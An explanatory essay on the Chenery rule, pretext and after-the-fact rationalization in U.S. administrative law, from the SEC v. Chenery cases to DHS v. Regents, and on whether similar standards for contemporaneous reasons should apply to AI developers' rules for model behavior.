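# Contemporaneous reasons, after-the-fact rationalization and pretext in justifying the rules that govern AI behavior

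## What it means for a reason to come too late or to be insincere

When an American government agency defends a decision in court, it has to rely on the reasons it gave when it made the decision, even if its lawyers later find better ones. Lawyers call this the Chenery rule, after a 1943 case. A newer line of cases concerns pretext, which is a stated reason that was not the real one. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, although the government had given that explanation when it made the decision.

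Companies that build AI models also make decisions that affect a great many people, such as what a chatbot will say about a drug overdose or an election, and they often explain those decisions only after someone complains. One can ask whether it would be reasonable to hold these companies to something like the agency rules, but current law does not do so. AI developers are not agencies, and no court applies the Chenery rule to how they set their models' behavior.

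### Agencies and the courts that review them

An agency is a body that a legislature creates to deal with a particular field, such as securities, medicines or air pollution. Congress typically gives it a broad instruction, such as to act "in the public interest", and leaves it to work out the details by making general rules or deciding individual cases. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes the difficulty this creates: agencies know more about their fields than the legislators who created them or the judges who oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their purpose.

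In judicial review, courts check whether an agency acted lawfully. For most discretionary decisions, the test is whether the agency was "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the choice, not whether she would have chosen the same. She works from the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. Caputo notes that a court can check these things even where it cannot judge whether the decision was correct.

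If the reasons fail, the court usually remands the decision to the agency, which must explain it properly or make the decision again. A remand does not mean that the agency chose wrongly. The agency may make the same choice again and win, as it did in the case that gave the Chenery rule its name.

### The two Chenery decisions

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company that owned shares in water, gas and electric companies. A 1935 statute had put such companies under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Commission could approve a reorganization only if it found the plan "fair and equitable" to the people affected. Federal's managers filed three plans that gave a stake in the new company to the class of stock that carried control of the old one. They withdrew all three when the Commission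 would not accept this. Their fourth plan, of March 1940, gave nearly everything to the holders of preferred stock, which usually receives dividends before ordinary shares.

Between November 1937 and June 1940, the managers, including C. T. Chenery, bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares on the open market for about $328,000. Under the fourth plan, these shares would have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock, with a book value of about $1.16 million. The managers frankly admitted that they had bought the shares to protect their own interests in the company.

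The Commission ruled against the managers even though it found no fraud or concealment and accepted that they had paid a fair price. It reasoned that managers of a company in reorganization are fiduciaries, who must put the interests of others before their own, and so may not trade in the company's stock while the plans are pending. Its order of 24 September 1941 let the other preferred stockholders convert their shares and made the managers surrender theirs at cost plus 4 percent interest. The Commission cited court decisions about trustees and other fiduciaries as authority and said it was merely applying principles the courts had already laid down.

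In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Commission lost because it had based its order on earlier court decisions that did not support it. Justice Felix Frankfurter found that none of the decisions it had cited stopped officers and directors from trading in their company's stock merely because of the posts they held, and the Commission conceded this. Its lawyers also argued that managers start this kind of reorganization and control its timing, and that the Commission had learned from long experience what they could do with that position. Frankfurter did not say that this was a bad reason, and he agreed that the Commission could set stricter standards than the courts had, but the Commission had not acted on that reason. The order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", so the Court sent the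 matter back.

Appeals courts, by contrast, uphold a lower court's correct result even when the judge gave a wrong reason for it. Frankfurter kept that practice and applied the stricter rule only to policy judgments that Congress had entrusted to the agency alone.

After the remand, the reorganized company asked the Commission to give the managers the same new stock as everyone else. On 7 February 1945 the Commission refused, this time arguing from the statute and its own experience. Managers draw up the plan and can amend it whenever they like, and they hear early what the Commission thinks of it. They control the dividend and accounting policies that affect the share price, and a manager who is buying stock has a motive to want the public to sell at a low price. The Commission thought it practically impossible to prove in such cases that no harm had been done, so it declined to make its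 decision depend on proof of bad intent.

A court of appeals thought that the 1943 ruling barred this. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on 23 June 1947 and upheld the refusal. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and that it was entitled to do so. The earlier ruling meant only that the order could not stand on the reasons the Commission had supplied; it did not give the managers a right to their profit. Murphy restated the rule that a court must judge such a decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and added the corollary that the agency must set out those grounds clearly enough that the court need not guess at them.

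Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Frankfurter. He saw no new evidence and no change in the statute, and concluded that the Court had changed. He complained that judicial review was becoming "a hopeless formality" for the person who seeks it. But he objected mainly that the Commission had penalized people for conduct that no rule forbade at the time, and the 1947 decision remains controversial on this point. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, attack the broad power that lawyers have since read into the decision, and point out that only four justices signed the opinion. They say they do not question the 1943 rule about reasons.

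So the managers lost before the Commission twice, and they gained only a better explanation from their victory in 1943. The main dispute about the rule is whether a better explanation is worth a second round of litigation.

### How a developer sets a model's behavior

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce similar text. Developers then use several tools to shape what the model does with that ability.

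Staff usually begin by writing down how the model should behave. The published version of such a document is called a model specification, though Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its version a constitution. During training, people and, increasingly, other AI models grade the model's answers against the written principles, and the training process adjusts the model to give the better-graded kind of answer more often. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the main method in current systems and adds that some models can also consult the specification before they answer. Once the model is in use, the developer can still steer it with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The developer can also install filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests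 or answers.

Some of these tools require much more deliberation than others. Retraining a model takes time and the work of many people. An employee with the right access can change a system prompt in minutes, and users may notice only that the answers are different. A business that builds a product on another company's model will often add its own system prompt, so a refusal may come from either company. Training also produces some behavior that nobody decided on.

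A value rule is a rule or deliberate setting that a developer uses to determine what its model treats as good, permitted or forbidden. It may be a line in the specification, an instruction to the graders, a sentence in the system prompt or a filter's threshold. Kolt and colleagues observe that companies write most of these policies themselves, that outsiders often cannot see how they chose one principle over another, and that the public has little say.

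An AI developer resembles an agency in combining wide discretion, wide effects and poor visibility, but the differences are just as real. Congress gave the SEC its powers, limited them by statute and told the courts to review its orders, whereas no legislature delegated anything to an AI developer. American law imposes no general duty on the developer to justify each value rule, so there is no administrative record, and a dissatisfied user cannot ask a court to send a rule back for reconsideration. Caputo draws on administrative law for a related question, when people should delegate decisions about AI governance to AI systems, and he concedes that many parts of it do not fit the problems of AI. Anyone who wants to apply the Chenery rule to developers has to show that this part does fit.

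### Stated at the time, and actually relied on

In an invented example, a developer introduces a rule on 3 March that makes its model decline to compare political parties' manifestos (the "manifesto rule"). Users protest on 20 April, and on 22 April the developer says that the aim was accuracy.

The company's explanation raises two questions. Did anyone state or record this reason on 3 March, when the company made the decision? And was accuracy in fact why the company made it? The answer to one doesn't settle the other, so there are four possible combinations.

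| Was accuracy the reason? | What happened at the company | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and relied on | The team acted because the model kept misquoting manifestos, and wrote that down on 3 March | Genuine contemporaneous reason |
| Stated but not relied on | The team wrote "accuracy" on 3 March, but acted because an executive feared offending the governing party | Pretext |
| Relied on but unstated | The team acted because of the misquotations and wrote nothing down | Belated disclosure |
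| Neither stated nor relied on | The team acted because of the executive's fear, and accuracy first came up after the protest | Post hoc rationalization |

The statement of 22 April could be identical in all four cases, so a user who reads it can't tell them apart. A dated note from 3 March would show that the reason wasn't added later, even if the company kept the note private until April, but it wouldn't show that the reason was true, since people can write down a false reason as promptly as a true one.

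A belated disclosure and a post hoc rationalization are both late reasons, meaning that the company first gives them after the decision. Courts often call any late reason a "post hoc rationalization", whether or not it was a real ground for the decision. The Chenery rule bars both, although it sounds as if it targets only made-up excuses.

The 1943 case may itself have involved a true reason given too late. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented together with Murphy and Justice Stanley Reed, did not believe that the Commission had set aside its own experience when it ruled against the managers. He assumed that its members, who were experts in the trade, had used what they knew to judge the purchases without spelling it out in the order. If Black was right, the Commission's lawyers were telling the Court about a real ground, but it helped the Commission no more than an invented one would have,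 because the order had left it out. Murphy, writing for the Court four years later, explained that if the Commission had meant to base new standards on its experience, it had failed to say so clearly enough.

A court that applied only the Chenery rule could miss a pretext. Suppose the developer were an agency and its note of 3 March said "accuracy". The court would ask only whether accuracy justified the manifesto rule. To consider the executive's fear, it would need the separate doctrine of pretext and evidence from outside the note.

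Short statements of the Chenery rule tend to blur the difference between a late reason and an insincere one. Lawson and Postell say the rule confines agencies to grounds they "actually relied upon" at the time. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation*, an entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, refers instead to the grounds the agency "articulated" when it decided. Caputo combines the two requirements, saying that agencies must give their true reasons and must not make up plausible ones after the fact. The wording usually does not matter, because the reasons an agency gives are normally taken to be its real ones. It does matter for the manifesto rule, because a real reason disclosed late passes only the test of actual reliance, while a pretext given at the time passes only the test of articulation. The Court's 1943 decision fits "articulated"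 better, since Frankfurter looked for the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based" and did not search outside the record for others.

It also matters exactly what the company claims on 22 April. If it says "The aim was accuracy", it is making a claim about what people had in mind in March. If nobody had accuracy in mind then, the claim is false, and the reason is a pretext as well as late. If the company instead says "We have looked at the rule again and are keeping it, because the model misquotes manifestos", it claims nothing about March, and it can be honest even if the thought first occurred to someone on 21 April. The SEC did something close to this in 1945, when it decided the matter again and gave new reasons for the new decision, without claiming that they had been its reasons all along.

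## Arguments for and against judging decisions only on their original reasons

The Chenery rule sometimes requires judges to reject an agency decision that they could easily defend themselves. American law is more lenient with most other decision-makers. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, a short article in a lawyers' newsletter, points out that courts reviewing a statute often ask only whether legislators could have had a reasonable justification for it, not how they actually reasoned. Frankfurter also exempted trial judges from the rule. Agencies once received similar leniency. In 1946, according to the law review article *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, a person who challenged an agency's general rule as arbitrary had to show that no plausible set of facts could support it. Today, the agency has to show that it had an adequate rationale when it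 acted.

Defenders of the Chenery rule therefore have to explain either what is special about agencies or what is wrong in general with reasons given after a decision. An argument that depends on what is special about agencies won't apply to a private company that develops AI.

### Delegated power

The traditional argument, from Frankfurter, is that Congress entrusted the policy judgment to the agency, so judges who uphold an order for a reason of their own are making a decision Congress did not ask them to make.

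At a 1998 debate, Judge Laurence Silberman described how easily judges can overstep. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, reported his remarks in *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999). In his example, a judge asks the agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether she means to argue a certain point. She wants to win, so she says yes, and the judge's idea becomes the agency's position. Silberman also explained why appeals courts are more lenient with trial courts than with agencies. An appeals court that repairs a trial judge's reasoning is still dealing with another court, but one that repairs an agency's reasoning is doing the work of another branch of government. *The Ordinary Remand Rule* (Walker, 2014) draws the same distinction.

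This argument is strong against reasons that judges or lawyers invent. It is much weaker when the head of the agency signs the late reason, because the body Congress chose has then made the judgment, though later than it should have.

Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, offers a constitutional argument that may fill the gap. American constitutional law limits how far Congress may delegate its lawmaking power, and courts usually ask only whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Stack argues that they have neglected another condition, which is that the delegation must require the agency to state its grounds for using the power. That condition would mean little if courts upheld decisions on grounds the agency never stated, so they need the Chenery rule to enforce it. This would also explain why Congress doesn't have to state its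 own reasons, since it isn't using delegated power. Stack concludes that the rule should apply even to the President when he acts under a statute.

An agency's duty to state its grounds does not by itself require it to state them at the time of the decision. The argument needs a further premise, that stating the grounds is part of using the power, much as signing is part of making a will, so nobody can do it afterwards. Others reject the constitutional claim altogether. *Chenery Unmasked* (2012), a long critique of the rule, treats it as one that judges made to encourage responsible agencies and save the courts' time, and can therefore change.

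### Public accountability

Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, bases the argument on political accountability instead. Many important agency decisions are political choices, and officials should face the consequences if the public dislikes those choices. But people can react only to the reasons they hear, and they mostly listen when officials announce the decision. If officials give a palatable reason then, and a court later upholds the decision for an unpopular one, they get their policy without facing the political consequences.

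Eidelson's main example is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). When the Trump administration announced the end of a program that protected some young immigrants from deportation, it said the law left it no choice. Nine months later it gave policy reasons, which the Supreme Court refused to consider. The new reasons appeared in a memorandum, and when Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 newspapers for the following week, he found no article that mentioned it. He had worked as a lawyer for some of the challengers, so he is not neutral about the case.

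Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ruling would achieve only some delay, because the agency could relabel the memorandum and issue it again. He turned out to be wrong. The 2022 *Brief of Professor Benjamin Eidelson as Amicus Curiae in Support of Reversal* reports that the administration "flinched" and kept the program rather than openly end it as a matter of policy.

That is one case, and few agency decisions attract as much attention. Eidelson concedes that the public takes so little interest in the vast majority of them that sending them back for the sake of political accountability would waste resources. He also acknowledges that the traditional case for the Chenery rule had little to do with public awareness. If public awareness is the aim, an official's prompt, dated note isn't enough, because outsiders can't respond to a reason that stays in a file.

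### Whether early reasons are better reasons

Supporters also expect the rule to improve decisions, because officials who know that judges will look only at their original reasons have a motive to find good ones in advance. The law professor Ronald Levin argued at the 1998 debate that once an agency has adopted a policy, it has a stake in it and will put forward any rationale that keeps it in place.

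Both halves of this argument are open to doubt. Officials often start the process with their minds made up, and Eidelson points out that even before a decision they have every motive to word their reasons to survive in court. He thinks late reasons are more suspect only because the agency is also defending the exact action it has already taken. Nicholas Bagley, another law professor, doubts that officials closely tailor their work to what a court might do years later. In *A Small Step to a Better APA* (2025), he argues that they already want to do the job properly, protect their credibility and stay out of court, and that slightly more forgiving judges would hardly change their behavior.

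*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested something close to the underlying claim by asking people for their thoughts and opinions on controversial political issues. Some participants expected to justify their opinions to another person, whose views they either knew or did not know, while others answered in confidence. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to an opinion. Among those who expected to justify themselves, people who had not yet committed and did not know the listener's views thought in a relatively flexible and self-critical way. People who had already committed spent most of their effort defending their position.

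So it seems better to ask for reasons early. But in the same experiment, people who knew the listener's views and had no earlier commitment to protect moved their opinions toward those views. An official who knows what the reviewing judges like to hear may do the same.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form any opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, hasn't revealed its own views, cares about accuracy, and cares more about how people reach a judgment than which judgment they reach. A court reviewing an agency fits much of this description, but an official who took office promising a particular policy formed her opinion long before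 she had to explain it.

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen studied how people adjust their standards to suit a candidate they prefer. Participants considered streetwise and formally educated applicants for police chief. They saw the same strengths in men and women, but decided that the job required whatever credentials the male applicant had. For a post as professor of women's studies, the bias favored women. When participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

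If this finding holds generally, it supports a stricter rule than Chenery, because the participants who judged fairly had chosen their criteria before they knew whom the criteria would favor. An agency can satisfy the Chenery rule by deciding first and writing its reasons afterward, as long as it issues both together. The experiments also tested individuals in artificial settings, whereas many people may work on an agency's decision over several months. They make the deliberation argument plausible but don't measure how much the Chenery rule improves decisions.

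### The moving target

A person who wants to challenge a decision has to gather evidence and arguments against the reason she was given. If the agency may offer a new reason whenever one fails, she has to start again each time, and the court never knows when its work is finished. Frankfurter had this in mind when he wrote in 1943 about the orderly functioning of review.

Eidelson ranks this as the least important of the modern justifications. He adds that it applies only when an agency defends its old decision with new reasons. If the agency withdraws the old decision and makes another, the challenger has a new decision to contest, but the reasons for it don't change during the challenge.

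Government lawyers complain that challengers often change their arguments on appeal. Christopher Wright, then the chief lawyer of the Federal Communications Commission, explained why at the Federalist Society debate. Before an agency adopts a general rule, it usually publishes a draft and invites comments. A company hires one team of lawyers to write its comments and often a different team to handle the appeal. The second team states the objection more clearly, so the agency's lawyer gives a clearer answer. That answer looks like a new reason, although the lawyer may only be applying the commissioners' original reasons to a point that nobody had put to them properly. Wright thought that judging agencies only on their original reasons could give challengers an unfair advantage.

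Levin suggested letting an agency's lawyer argue that a position had been part of the agency's thinking all along, even though the agency had not expressed it clearly. This would help the agency in Wright's example, but it would also help an agency whose lawyer had just thought of the reason, unless the court could tell the difference.

### Sending a decision back for nothing

Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, began *Chenery Revisited* (1969) with a railroad case he had helped decide. Mendoza and Planert, two trade lawyers, retell it in detail in *Agency Remands* (2008). The Interstate Commerce Commission had used several formulas to set the price one railroad would have to pay for some smaller lines. Friendly's court found that one formula "made extraordinarily little sense" but that the others supported the price well enough. It refused to send the case back for an "exercise in futility",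 and the Supreme Court agreed in 1968. Friendly wanted to know why the Chenery rule had not required a remand.

Friendly concluded that lawyers were using one name, Chenery, for three different problems. Sometimes an agency has explained too little, and the court in effect asks, "Do you really mean it?" Sometimes the agency has made poor or incomplete findings, although it may have been right about the law and the facts. Friendly reserved the Chenery label for cases in which the agency explained its decision but gave a reason that a court could not uphold. Even then, he thought a court should send the decision back only if there was "a significant chance" that the agency would have decided differently without the error.

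Friendly remarked that the managers in the original case must have wondered "whether the game had been worth the candle". But he also saw a benefit in remands. An agency that starts again from a sound reason may keep its basic conclusion but add exceptions or qualifications that it had no cause to consider when it relied on a bad one. For example, a factory that loses twice may get a narrower order the second time.

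*Chenery Unmasked* goes further and rejects a categorical ban on late reasons. It argues that late reasons are sometimes sensible, that judges know this and quietly work around the ban, and that the law has become confused as a result. It argues that courts should instead openly ask whether considering the late reason is reasonable in the case before them. The article quotes Judge Patricia Wald, who would have relaxed the ban on lawyers' new explanations before any other part of the duty to give reasons. She meant explanations that would win the case and that everyone knows the agency would gladly adopt.

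However, a more flexible test raises Silberman's worry again. A judge has to predict how the agency would use its discretion in order to decide that a late reason is sensible and that the agency would gladly adopt it. She may easily mistake her own view for the agency's. Under a strict rule, judges don't have to make that prediction, although some remands will be useless.

The dispute would be easier to settle if people knew how often agencies change their minds after a remand. Members of the 1998 panel could imagine an agency simply adopting its lawyers' new argument, or overreacting to its defeat and abandoning a sound policy, and they concluded that they needed more data. Even an unchanged result is ambiguous, because the agency may have honestly reconsidered or may have written up a conclusion it never meant to revisit. Mendoza and Planert raise the latter possibility about the SEC, since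 the Court's 1943 opinion had shown the agency which reasons would work.

### Harmless errors

Congress gave courts another reason to avoid useless remands in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells them to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error. Under that rule, a court does not overturn a decision for a mistake that did no harm. This fits awkwardly with a rule that requires courts to send a case back so that the agency can determine whether the mistake mattered.

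Lower courts have mostly handled the conflict by making exceptions. Bagley (2023), in *Chenery in the Trenches*, reports that every federal appeals court upholds some defective decisions when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again. The mistake is typically a factual one on a minor point, and examples are most common in disability and immigration cases. Courts sometimes also excuse a serious mistake when the rest of the evidence is overwhelming, but this is less common and more controversial.

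The Supreme Court was much stricter in *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had removed Harry Calcutt, a former chief executive, from banking and fined him $125,000 over his handling of loans to a group of family companies. Its board blamed him for three losses to his bank: a $30,000 write-off on one loan, $6.4 million on other loans, and the cost of investigations, audits and lawyers.

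An appeals court found that the board had misunderstood the law, which required a closer causal link between Calcutt's conduct and the harm than the board had looked for. He was responsible for the $30,000 and for only part of the $6.4 million, and the professional costs did not count. The court still upheld the penalties by two votes to one, because it thought substantial evidence supported them.

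The Supreme Court reversed, and the government's own lawyer agreed that the case should have gone back to the FDIC. The justices accepted that a remand may be unnecessary when there is not "the slightest uncertainty" about the outcome, but said they had applied this exception only in narrow circumstances, such as where the law required the agency to act as it did. The FDIC could choose whether to punish Calcutt and how severely. The ruling is easy to understand, since a board that blamed him for a much smaller loss might well choose a smaller fine. Bagley mainly objected that the Court had stated the exception too narrowly for other cases and had not mentioned Congress's instruction about harmless errors.

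Two years later the Court retreated somewhat. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) arose after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let companies sell e-cigarette products in dessert, candy and fruit flavors. The agency had said it would consider the companies' plans for keeping the products away from minors, but then did not review each plan. As Bagley recounts, the FDA admitted this mistake but called it harmless, because it had looked at a number of such plans and found all of them inadequate. The appeals court rejected that argument, relying on *Calcutt*. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices unanimously held on 2 April 2025 that the appeals court had used the wrong standard, and told it to reconsider the question.

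They gave only partial guidance on the right standard. A remand may be unnecessary if an agency made many findings and only one is unsound, or if the error had no bearing on the procedure or the substance of the decision. But according to The Regulatory Review, an online publication on regulation, an agency may still face a remand even if it shows that it would have reached the same result. Later that spring, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railroad in Utah, the Court said that a flawed environmental report need not undo an agency's approval of a project unless there is reason to believe that a fuller report might lead the agency to refuse it. This is close to Friendly's 1969 test, although the Court was writing about environmental reports, not late reasons in general.

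Whether an error is harmless depends on the purpose of the Chenery rule. If the purpose is to get the right result, an error that could not have changed the result did no harm. If the purpose is to let the public respond to the real reason, the harm has already happened when people hear the wrong one. Eidelson recognizes that this second view could be extended until no late reason was ever harmless, but he does not think the Court has gone that far. He would have judges decide case by case and consider the public's lost opportunity to respond.

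### What carries over to a private developer

The delegation argument does not directly apply to AI developers. A developer has power over its model because it built the model and people choose to use it, so a court that accepted a reason offered after the fact would not be making a decision that Congress had assigned to someone else. The argument could become relevant if a statute let developers make certain decisions on the public's behalf.

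The argument from public accountability applies only partly to AI developers. Users can't vote a developer's managers out of office, but they can complain or switch to another product, and journalists and legislators can put pressure on the company. All of them need to know the real reason for a decision to respond sensibly. The argument would be stronger if people came to depend on AI systems. Caputo notes that agencies must follow procedural rules when they distribute essential benefits, and suggests that access to computing power for AI may one day be important enough to justify similar rules for companies.

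The argument about deliberation applies much better to companies, because people think about their own past decisions in the same way whether a company or a government employs them. If the staff behind the manifesto rule know that an informed outsider will ask for their reasons, and they can't predict her views, they have some incentive to look for objections before they settle on the rule. They could also use the method from Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment and decide how many misquotations would justify the rule before they learn which party's manifesto the model misquotes most.

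Caputo proposes something similar inside AI companies, though for decisions they delegate to AI systems. If an AI system allocated the staff and time for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, the company could require an explanation for each allocation and a human's approval for very large shifts. No court would be involved, but requiring explanations loses much of its effect if nobody objects when the reasons change. Judges disregard reasons that an agency gives late, and an auditor, a large customer or a regulator would have to do the same with a developer's late reasons.

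The moving-target argument depends on someone being able to review the decision. Suppose the developer says that the manifesto rule is about accuracy, and a customer spends a month showing that the model now quotes manifestos correctly. If the developer then says its real worry was legal risk, the customer has wasted her month. She has a fair complaint if the developer promised to reconsider the rule on the evidence. An ordinary user who was never offered a review loses less when the reason changes, although she may trust the developer less. Wright's objection also applies here. A developer can't foresee every user complaint, and a new answer to a new complaint isn't necessarily a new reason for the rule.

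Developers could reply that a private business should not have to justify its products. A newspaper doesn't owe readers an account of its editorial line, and American courts generally presume that company directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. This is a serious objection to a legal duty to give reasons, but a weaker one to an auditor or customer choosing to give less weight to reasons offered after the fact, because that choice doesn't limit the company's freedom.

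A legal duty to publish reasons could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the amendment by making large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, and said that courts should ask whether requiring platforms to explain why they removed posts unduly burdens that expression. Both cases concerned social media, and a value rule for a chatbot may call for a different analysis. A duty to keep a private, dated record would probably raise a smaller First Amendment problem than a duty to publish. It would help deliberation almost as much but do little for public accountability.

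A more practical concern is that requiring reasons at the time could delay urgent changes. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice, an employee should change the system prompt at once, without waiting for a committee to agree on the reasons. She can still write one dated sentence explaining the change as she makes it, and the company can make a more considered decision the following week.

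Starting again is also easy for a developer. Eleven years passed between the opening of the FDIC's investigation and the Supreme Court's order to reconsider Calcutt's case. A developer that decides its original reason was inadequate can readopt the manifesto rule the same afternoon and openly give the new reason, so Friendly's complaint about pointless remands has little force here. But this ease also removes part of the benefit. Eidelson trusts an agency's new decision partly because the agency has to stop defending the old one and start over. A developer gives up almost nothing by readopting a rule, so the new date tells an outsider very little about whether the company means what it now says.

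## A new decision or a fuller account of the old one

When an agency or a company issues a statement weeks after a decision, it may be explaining more fully the reasons it had at the time, which lawyers call amplification, or deciding the matter again, which they call new action. Amplification leaves the old decision in force with its old date, so it may not bring in new reasons. New action may rest on any lawful reason, but it takes effect only from its own date, and the agency has to follow whatever procedure applies to a new decision. The Supreme Court drew this distinction most clearly in the case about young immigrants that Eidelson uses as his main example.

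### Two memoranda about one program

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, or DACA, for people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal status. DHS agreed not to deport participants for two years at a time, a commitment lawyers call forbearance. Under separate regulations, participants could get permission to work and qualify for benefits such as Social Security. About 700,000 people took part. DHS later planned a similar program for as many as 4.3 million parents, but a federal appeals court blocked it, mainly because the program would have made them eligible for those benefits.

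On 4 September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised DHS that DACA had the same legal defects. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting head of DHS, ended the program. The only reason she gave was that DACA was unlawful. DHS would take no new applications, but people whose permission ran out within six months could renew it once.

Several groups sued, and in April 2018 John Bates, a federal trial judge in Washington, held that Duke had left her legal conclusion "virtually unexplained". He set her decision aside but suspended his order for 90 days so that DHS could end the program again with a better explanation.

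Kirstjen Nielsen, who had by then replaced Duke, answered in June 2018 that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision to end DACA, rather than making a new one. She gave three reasons for thinking the decision sound. The first was that the program was illegal. The second was that, even if it was legal, there were serious doubts about its legality, and DHS should avoid legally questionable policies. The third was about policy: Congress should be the one to protect a whole class of immigrants, DHS should use its discretion case by case, and it should send a message that it would enforce the law against everyone.

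In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Chief Justice John Roberts held that Nielsen had chosen to amplify Duke's reasons and so had to keep to them. He drew the limits of amplification from two older cases. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the official who licenses national banks had rejected a proposed bank in a curt letter that said the area did not need one. An official who has indicated the deciding reason, even that briefly, may elaborate on it later but may not add others. Roberts took the phrase "a fuller explanation of the agency's reasoning at the time of the agency action" from *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990), a dispute over a steel company's pension plans.

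Roberts then compared the two memoranda. Duke had relied only on DACA's illegality. Roberts treated Nielsen's doubts about legality as a related but different reason, because an agency that believes a program is illegal presumably has to do something about it, while an agency that is merely unsure may decide to wait. He found none of Nielsen's policy reasons in Duke's memorandum, Sessions's letter or the appeals court's analysis. The government argued that Duke had also been worried about a lawsuit. She had mentioned a letter in which Texas threatened to sue, but only as background, and she never wrote that she was ending DACA to avoid litigation.

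Duke's own reason could not support her decision. The finding of illegality concerned work permits and benefits, and she had not explained why DHS should also end forbearance. Nor had she considered the people who had started degrees, businesses and families in reliance on the program. The Court held, by five votes to four, that her decision was arbitrary and capricious. Nielsen had at least addressed reliance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented on this point, thought her memorandum would have been sufficient if the Court had considered it.

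### How close the two reasons have to be

Bates (2018), in *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Trump*, had already compared the same memoranda and reached a different result. He excluded only the reason about sending a message. He accepted the doubts about legality as amplification because Sessions had referred to imminent litigation and the rule of law. He thought Nielsen's view that Congress should decide built on Duke's remark that Congress had repeatedly rejected similar legislation. Duke had also noted that DHS could not identify applications that officials had refused purely on discretion, and he thought this was close enough to Nielsen's preference for case-by-case decisions. DHS still lost because Bates found that most of these reasons were legal arguments presented as policy, and that they were poorly explained.

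Bates mostly asked whether the subject had come up before, while the Supreme Court asked whether Duke had given it as a reason for her decision. Duke had mentioned the missing refusals as a sign that DACA was unlawful, whereas Nielsen cited them to argue that DACA was bad policy even if it was lawful. Bates noticed this difference and still considered Nielsen's reason.

The Supreme Court's approach seems better, because a long memorandum touches on so many subjects that a determined lawyer can find an early hint of almost any new reason in it. Bates himself saw this risk. The closest match for the "message" reason was a phrase about the national interest in Sessions's letter, and he rejected it as far too vague because nearly any policy reason could count as an explanation of it.

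### What each choice would have cost

Bates pointed out in a footnote that Nielsen could have used all her reasons if she had ended DACA again. That would not have taken long, because neither she nor Duke had to publish a draft and invite comments. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, calls her choice not to do so "one of the most avoidable mistakes in recent administrative law history".

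Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, thinks the government's choice not to make a new decision was a deliberate tactic. A new decision would probably have ended the pending lawsuits and forced the parties to start over, and the government told the Supreme Court that it did not want to "reset this protracted litigation". DHS might also have had to give participants another six months' notice. The administration had told the public that the law left it no choice, and it would have had to announce that it was choosing to end the program.

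By keeping Duke's decision, DHS kept the decision's original date and its place in the appeals. But DHS had to rely on a reason that Bates had already rejected, and the reasons that might have succeeded came too late. According to Eidelson, the government did not clearly argue that Nielsen's memorandum was a new decision until its last written brief to the Supreme Court, after saying the opposite to get the case there faster.

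DHS eventually took new action on DACA. Walters reports that in July 2020 Chad Wolf, then the department's acting head, froze new enrollment, restricted participants' travel abroad and made renewals less generous. Wolf gave far more policy reasons than Duke or Nielsen had, and put off deciding whether to end the program.

### Does it matter who gives the late reason?

Kavanaugh thought the majority had misunderstood the rule, which in his view stops lawyers and judges from inventing reasons for an agency but lets the head of the agency explain its policy. He quoted an appeals court opinion in which Merrick Garland wrote that the rule "is not a time barrier which freezes an agency's exercise of its judgment". He also found it odd to refuse to read a cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the case back for her department to explain itself. He accepted that courts might be stricter about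 decisions in individual cases, which settle a person's past rights. But Duke had set a general policy for the future, and Kavanaugh knew of no case in which the Court had excluded an agency's official explanation of such a policy.

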